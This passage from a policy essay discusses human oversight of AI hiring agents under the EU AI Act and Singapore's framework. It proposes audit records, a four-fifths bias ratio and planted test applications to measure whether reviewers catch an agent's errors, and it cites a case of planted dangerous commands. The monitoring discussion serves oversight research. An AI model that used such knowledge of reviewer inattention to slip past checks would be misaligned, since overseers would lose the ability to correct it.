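Defenders also argue that without a tier nobody would be accountable. Assigning oversight to someone gives a rejected applicant somebody to complain about and a regulator a place to start. This is a real benefit, as the chatbot example shows, but only if the employer remains responsible alongside the overseer. If a company gives one recruiter an afternoon to review 500 applications, naming the recruiter as overseer mostly identifies who to blame. Article 26 partly guards against this by requiring the deployer to support the overseer, which goes further than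 NHS England's rule that clinicians remain fully responsible for a scribe's notes.

Green's alternative would keep the tier but shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight is effective. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This suits governments better than private employers, which don't answer to voters. But the requirement for evidence could easily apply to employers too, and the European standards still in preparation would be an obvious place for it.

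### What each framework would have to measure

Under the Act, employers will have logs of what the system did, but they also need records of what the recruiter reviewing its rankings did. Useful records would show whether the recruiter opened the application before accepting the ranking, how long they spent on it, and what they changed. A fall in reading time over several months, with no change in the applications, would be an early sign that review is becoming less careful.

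The records should also cover results after the person has intervened, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend. *Designing for Ethical AI* describes one simple measure, the American four-fifths rule, which flags possible bias when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's. An employer could calculate the ratio of the two rates before and after the recruiter's review. If the agent shortlisted 10% of men and 7% of women, the ratio would be 0.70. If the recruiter's final list had the same ratio, the review would not have narrowed the gap.

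A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. The employer also needs to know applicants' gender or ethnicity to calculate the ratio, and data protection law can make this information difficult to obtain. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing some data to detect bias, which should make this easier.

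Singapore's framework already includes measures of reviewers' behaviour, but not of whether their decisions are right. An organisation could measure this by planting test cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. In recruitment, these could be pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. If the agent ranks the man higher, the test is whether the recruiter corrects it. The override rate would then measure how often reviewers correct known mistakes, and a fall from one quarter to the next would show that they were catching a smaller share. IMDA recommends a new governance review when an organisation changes an agent's autonomy, but reviewers' attention can decline without anyone deciding to change anything, so only repeated tests would show it.

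Neither set of measures covers the recruiter with the private chatbot. A central register lists only the agents an organisation knows about, and the Act's logs exist only for systems with logging. The employer could still compare the work a recruiter produces with the reading the official system records. If a recruiter shortlists from 200 applications but the system shows only 30 opened, then either nobody assessed the other 170 or something outside the system did. A recruiter who downloads all 200 in one file leaves a similar trace. Neither pattern proves that the recruiter used a chatbot, but both give the employer a reason to ask how they made the shortlist.
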